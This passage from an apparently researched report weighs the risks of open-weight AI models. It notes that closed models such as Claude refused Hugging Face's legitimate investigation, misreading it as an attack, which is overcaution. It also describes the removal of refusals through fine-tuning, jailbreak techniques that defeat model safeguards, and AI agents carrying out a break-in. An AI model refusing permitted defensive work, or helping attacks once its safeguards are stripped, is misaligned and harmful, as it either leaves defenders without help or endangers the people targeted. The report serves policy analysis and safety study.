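People have also modified open language models so that they stop refusing requests, and many share the results on Hugging Face. In 2024 the site listed about 600 models modified by one popular method. By May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, and by October CBS News found more than 8,000.

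These numbers show that modified models have become much easier to find, but they don't measure how much harm people do with them. The same model can appear many times in different sizes and formats. A listing may have no users, or someone may have downloaded the model once and used it thousands of times. And a small model that agrees to every request may know too little to help with a serious crime.

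Many users have good reasons for wanting such a model. Security researchers need to study attacks, and the police may want to simulate what a terrorist would do. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR, the American public radio network, that a small group of companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. He argued that leaving unrestricted models only to the powerful would make existing power permanent. This is the most extreme argument for open release, and it depends on the harm from these models staying small.

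The evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. Someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a criminal forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls received a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. Neither case shows that anyone carried out a crime, or that the AI provided anything unavailable elsewhere.

### Why the record exaggerates the role of closed models

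A company that runs a closed model can see what people do with it. Anthropic, for example, banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to write malware or other tools for attacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Nobody has a comparable list for the open model GLM, because its developer can't see what happens on other people's computers.

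This can greatly distort the record. Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and 1,000 use open ones. If companies catch 300 of the first group and investigators happen to find 10 of the second, 97% of known cases involve closed models. If the number using open models doubled to 2,000 and investigators found 20 of them, closed models would still account for 94% of known cases. RUSI's finding is compatible with widespread criminal use of open models, but isn't evidence for it.

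Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases, not typical ones. It sells only closed models, so it benefits when readers see that it can catch criminals. But the same cases show that its safeguards often failed to stop people from starting an attack, and supporters of open models can use that against it. Since ChatGPT and Claude have so many users, finding many criminals among them wouldn't show that closed models are more prone to misuse.

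Better evidence would come from people who find crimes without monitoring how the model is used. A messaging company can notice a scam regardless of which AI wrote the messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), for instance, describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Police who seize a suspect's computer can check which models are on it, and a security company called in after an attack may find traces of the software the attackers used. If investigators recorded whether the model was open or closed in every such case, the share of cases involving open models would be much more informative than it is now.

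Some use of open models is also visible to the companies that host them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these companies know which models their customers are running, and could work with developers to watch for misuse. This wouldn't catch misuse of a model on a private machine, but few criminals own the hardware needed to run the largest open models.

The bias is probably smaller for sexual images, because the images themselves circulate and other people find them. That is one reason to put this harm at the top of a ranking by strength of evidence:

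| Harm | Known use of open models | Evidence that open release has made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images, including child abuse | The most common tools for AI-made child abuse images | Strong, but the size of the increase is unknown |
| Hacking | Growing interest on forums, and some paid services | Weak, since most known cases used closed models |
| Propaganda | Large-scale use described in one Chinese official's reports | Weak, since the organisation had many other resources |
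| Fraud | Mostly discussion on forums | Very weak, although scammers could easily switch |
| Planning violent attacks | Isolated claims | Almost none |

The ranking does not measure how serious each harm could become. A single successful attack with a biological weapon could do more damage than everything else in the table. No such attack is on record so far, but that is only modest reassurance about more capable models.

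### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

Open models have also helped people defend themselves. Hugging Face used them to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models refused. According to CBS News, the closed models included Claude Opus and Fable, whose safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because an investigator and a hacker may both show a model some malicious code and ask what it does. Suppose a closed model receives 10,000 requests about hacking in a day, and 100 of them come from criminals. A filter that blocks 90% of the criminals' requests and 5% of the others will stop 90 criminal requests and 495 legitimate ones. Stricter filters block more criminals, but they usually block more defenders too.

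Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, has a slightly different explanation. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, he says Hugging Face used open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. If he is right, AI companies could have helped by approving more defenders in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos. If the filters were the problem, the companies would also need to misjudge users' intentions less often.

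Either way, Hugging Face needed help at once. It could run an open model on its own computers without asking anyone's permission or sending the records of the attack to another company. This was a real advantage, although Hugging Face makes its money from hosting open models and so has an interest in publicising the story.

The benefit of open models, however, should be judged as their risk is, against what would have happened without them. Hugging Face could have used ordinary security tools, worked more slowly, or persuaded a closed developer to lift the restrictions. Nobody has measured how much time the open models saved. Many similar cases may also never have become public, because defensive use on private machines is as invisible as misuse.

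The break-in also contradicts Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders will have better access to the best tools. The attackers were advanced closed models with their safeguards off, while the defender could use only models it could download. Defenders may still have the advantage in more ordinary cases. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and fix flaws may stay ahead of attackers who use open ones. That advantage lasts only until open models catch up, which recently took four to seven months in hacking. A lead that short would give little protection to a hospital that takes a year to update its software.

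## Could an open model be too dangerous to release, and can it be made safer?

Most of the harms from open models so far are ones people can fight case by case, as when a website takes down an image or a bank blocks a payment to a scammer. A more capable model might help someone kill thousands of people, and its developer could not take back the copies people had already downloaded. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

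Suppose a fault in a model lets criminals do $10 million of damage a month. The owner of a closed model might find and fix it within two months, after $20 million of damage. With an open-weight model, the damage might continue for three years, until the model was too outdated to be useful, and total $360 million. To keep the expected damage equal, the open developer would have to be 18 times less likely to release a model with such a fault. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open releases than for closed ones.

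Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any of them, so developers can only hope to make removal slow and expensive. Removal is already expensive for the largest models, and Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to manage it. But one such group could publish its modified copy for everyone else to use.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

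Developers of open models have often reported how many harmful requests the model refuses. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what the model can do after someone removes the refusals, so before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers assumed skilled attackers who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not have trained such a model from scratch.

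The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer questions about laboratory work, including ones that required finding mistakes another OpenAI model had planted in written procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The refusals had hidden a lot of ability. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the model that OpenAI released scores about zero because it refuses to answer. The modified model scored above 20%, which is OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three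 to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1.

The hacking training achieved very little. In simulated computer networks, the model couldn't complete any attacks without hints. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These are general weaknesses rather than gaps in its knowledge of hacking.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help with creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the modified model below High in both biology and hacking. Another open model already did about as well on most of the biology tests.

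OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, but the comparison was unfavourable to gpt-oss in one respect. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, which might also have become more dangerous if retrained. On the other hand, real attackers might have better data or tools than the researchers, and most of the tests used harmless tasks that need similar skills to weapons work.

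Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, since small increases add up over many releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of a later model, shows the temptation to look only at marginal risk. It concludes that Beam adds nothing to the risk from chemistry, partly because Beam's knowledge is similar to that of other open-weight models. The next developer can make the same argument by comparing its model with Beam.

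### Hacking skills a year later

The reassuring result about hacking soon went out of date. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-protected software. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 24.4%, and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%. These are Z.ai's own figures. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made the improvement entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2.

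GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another organisation with Z.ai's skill and chips could have tried the same thing. Few criminals have either, but some governments have both. OpenAI's researchers had gained little from fine-tuning for hacking, but they started with a weaker model and a small set of puzzles. Tests before release can therefore miss abilities that somebody adds later without training a new model.

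Other evidence suggests less cause for alarm. In July 2026, the American and British governments tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average.

The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses, so criminals would not need to remove its refusals for such tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. But a model that refuses this consistently may also refuse people who are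 investigating an attack, as Hugging Face discovered.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. The paper appeared on the website of Anthropic, which sells Claude in competition with GLM. Some other closed models are less secure than Claude. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to make Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignore their safeguards on almost any request, though the models' owners can block those methods for every user.

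### Can AI help a novice in a laboratory?

Answering questions about viruses is different from growing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with complex work in a real laboratory. The main outcome was whether participants completed a series of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a way of making viruses from their genetic material. Access to language models did not increase the number who succeeded.

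Very few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI doubled the true success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with 100 people in each group would fail to detect this about three times out of four, by the usual statistical standard. In further analyses, the researchers found that AI helped people start tasks and get further through the procedures. Participants still rated YouTube more helpful than any of the language models, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

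These results are better evidence about laboratory skill than those of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices answered questions or did biology on a computer. But the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones might help more, especially if they could watch the work through a camera and point out mistakes.

A trained biologist may also benefit more than a novice, because someone who already knows how to keep cells alive may lack only the knowledge a model can supply. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker, including their knowledge, money and time, before designing a test. A model could be safe for every novice in the trial to use and still help a well-funded group with one good virologist.

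### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can make it usable again. A developer can instead remove dangerous documents from the training data, so the model never learns what they contain. The developer might use a quick check to flag documents with suspicious words, then a slower one to choose which of those to discard. To add the missing knowledge, an attacker would have to find the documents and train the model on them.

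Dangerous documents are rare, so even a filter that makes few mistakes can remove more harmless documents than dangerous ones. If 100 documents in a million were dangerous, a filter that caught 95% of them and wrongly removed 1% of the rest would discard 95 dangerous documents and about 10,000 harmless ones. Losing too many harmless documents could make the model worse at ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering training data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to Casper and colleagues, the filter greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and this effect withstood tampering better than other safeguards did. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on research priorities, describes careful selection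 of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Casper helped write all three papers, so they aren't independent endorsements.

OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving the text is much weaker than removing it, though, since a model can still learn a fact from 50 documents instead of 100. Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible benefit, because attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on the biology text that OpenAI had left out.

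Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of knowledge. Much of what a model needs to know to help with a biological weapon is specialised, and most users would not need it. Knowledge of hacking overlaps far more with ordinary work. Preventing break-ins requires knowing how they happen, so a model without that knowledge would write less secure code. Hacking also depends heavily on general skills such as planning and persistence, which the modified gpt-oss lacked and every AI developer wants to improve.

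Even in biology, a filtered model that can search the web might find the missing information there. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so the method can't repair a model that is already public. And a developer may not discover that the filter failed until after months of training, when starting again would be very expensive.

### Who gains more from wide access?

The signatories of the July 2026 letter defended open models partly by arguing that wide access helps defenders. Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the opposite seemed at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Developing a defence and getting it to everyone would take years, even with a crash programme like the American one for Covid-19 vaccines.

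Anthropic sells only closed models, so it would gain if governments made open releases harder. Amodei denies that he wants to protect his business, and he opposes a ban on American companies' use of open models, even though a ban would have helped Anthropic. He says such a ban would do nothing to stop criminals, since they rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. He also calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and worries more about authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI, whether or not they release it.

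In hacking, whether an open model is too dangerous to release depends on how quickly defenders can use what they learn. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. That is true when a software maker finds a flaw and its customers' computers install the fix automatically. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue is exaggerating, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Zhang adds that a defender must guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

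The letter is therefore most convincing about software that updates itself and least about viruses, because nobody can quickly update everyone's immune system. Some biological defences could work earlier. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking orders for custom-made DNA, for example, but such defences don't require the public to have a powerful model.

### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander thinks critics of open models should wait before campaigning against them. In the Astral Codex Ten post on open weights, he predicts that people will resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but will demand drastic action after the first one. He concludes that campaigning early makes sense only if the first disaster would come too late to serve as a warning. He thinks this would be true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was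 ready.

Alexander thinks criminal hacking is different because if open models cause billions of dollars of damage, governments will ban them long before the internet collapses. He finds biological attacks more frightening, but notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that the median incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. An early attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then panic and act.

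The strongest objection, which Alexander raises, is that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a catastrophic one. Suppose someone attempts an attack every two years on average, and AI takes a year to go from making attacks twice as deadly to making them a thousand times as deadly. The chance of no attempt in that year is about 61%. Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more common. If it made them four times as common, that chance would fall to about 14%, which is still high when the next attack could be a catastrophe.

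An attempted attack is also useful as a warning only if investigators realise that AI helped, and an attacker who ran an open model on a private computer might leave little evidence. Even if the attack led to a ban, every model released before the ban would still be in circulation, including any released after the attack. Alexander's plan works only if those models are not yet capable of helping with a much worse attack.

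Alexander expects hacking alone to alarm governments before biology becomes that dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small test of this, and the response so far has been far from panic. The break-in led to lawsuits, open letters and an accord that no court can enforce, but by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. It involved closed models and harmed few people, so a worse attack with an open model might produce a stronger reaction.

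*Beyond the Binary* argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Alexander's case is much stronger for hacking, where attacks happen every day and most do limited damage, than for biology. It is also mainly advice to campaigners, who have limited influence. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can avoid the risk without persuading anyone.

### Release rules

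Governments and developers have several options short of a ban:

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Everyone gets the model at once, including defenders | Nobody can reverse a mistake |
| Release after a delay | Defenders can fix flaws first | Helps little where defences take years |
| Access for vetted users | The owner can monitor use and cut people off | Users depend on the owner again |
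| Mandatory testing | Harmless models stay available | Tests can miss dangers |
| Ban on open release | Stops new releases where governments can enforce it | Blocks harmless models and leaves old copies in use |

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Anthropic's vetted partners found more than 10,000 flaws using its restricted Mythos model. If software makers started with 10,000 flaws and fixed 1,500 a month, they would have about 9,250 left after two weeks and 2,500 after five months.

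A developer could combine the two approaches by giving vetted defenders access first and publishing the weights later if nothing alarming happened. Casper and colleagues think this could help the developer notice unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. But the developer would decide who counts as a defender, and supporters of open models want to escape that kind of control.

Amodei prefers mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biology and AI that might defy its makers. They would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones from start-ups and universities. The effect on open models would depend heavily on how regulators treated safeguards. If they tested every model with its safeguards removed, they would have to block a closed model whenever they blocked an equally capable open one. If they counted safeguards only in closed models, because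 anyone who downloads an open model can remove them, Anthropic could sell a model that an open developer was forbidden to publish. The second approach reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also protect Anthropic from competition.

The machine-learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, says that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A regulator would therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept, and should accept less when nobody can withdraw the model.

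The European Union treats the most capable open and closed models much alike. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties to document their models for regulators and customers. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. A voluntary code explains how to comply. It covers risks including hacking and loss of control, according to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). Because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards beforehand.

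The United States has no comparable law. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly excluded open models at the time of The Next Web's reporting. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that a rival draft Anthropic had circulated would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard might work for a closed model, which a court can order off the market, but for an open model the government would need its evidence before the weights were released.

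None of these bills could stop a developer in Beijing from publishing a model. American officials could order websites such as Hugging Face to remove it, but people could download it elsewhere. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, and China's rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic risks from hacking or biology. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons made with AI, since an epidemic would threaten its people too.

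Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but some of its staff later worked with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI on Tse and colleagues' framework, which covers hacking and biological weapons. The framework is voluntary, so it will make a difference only if Z.ai is willing to hold back a model that its rivals might release anyway.
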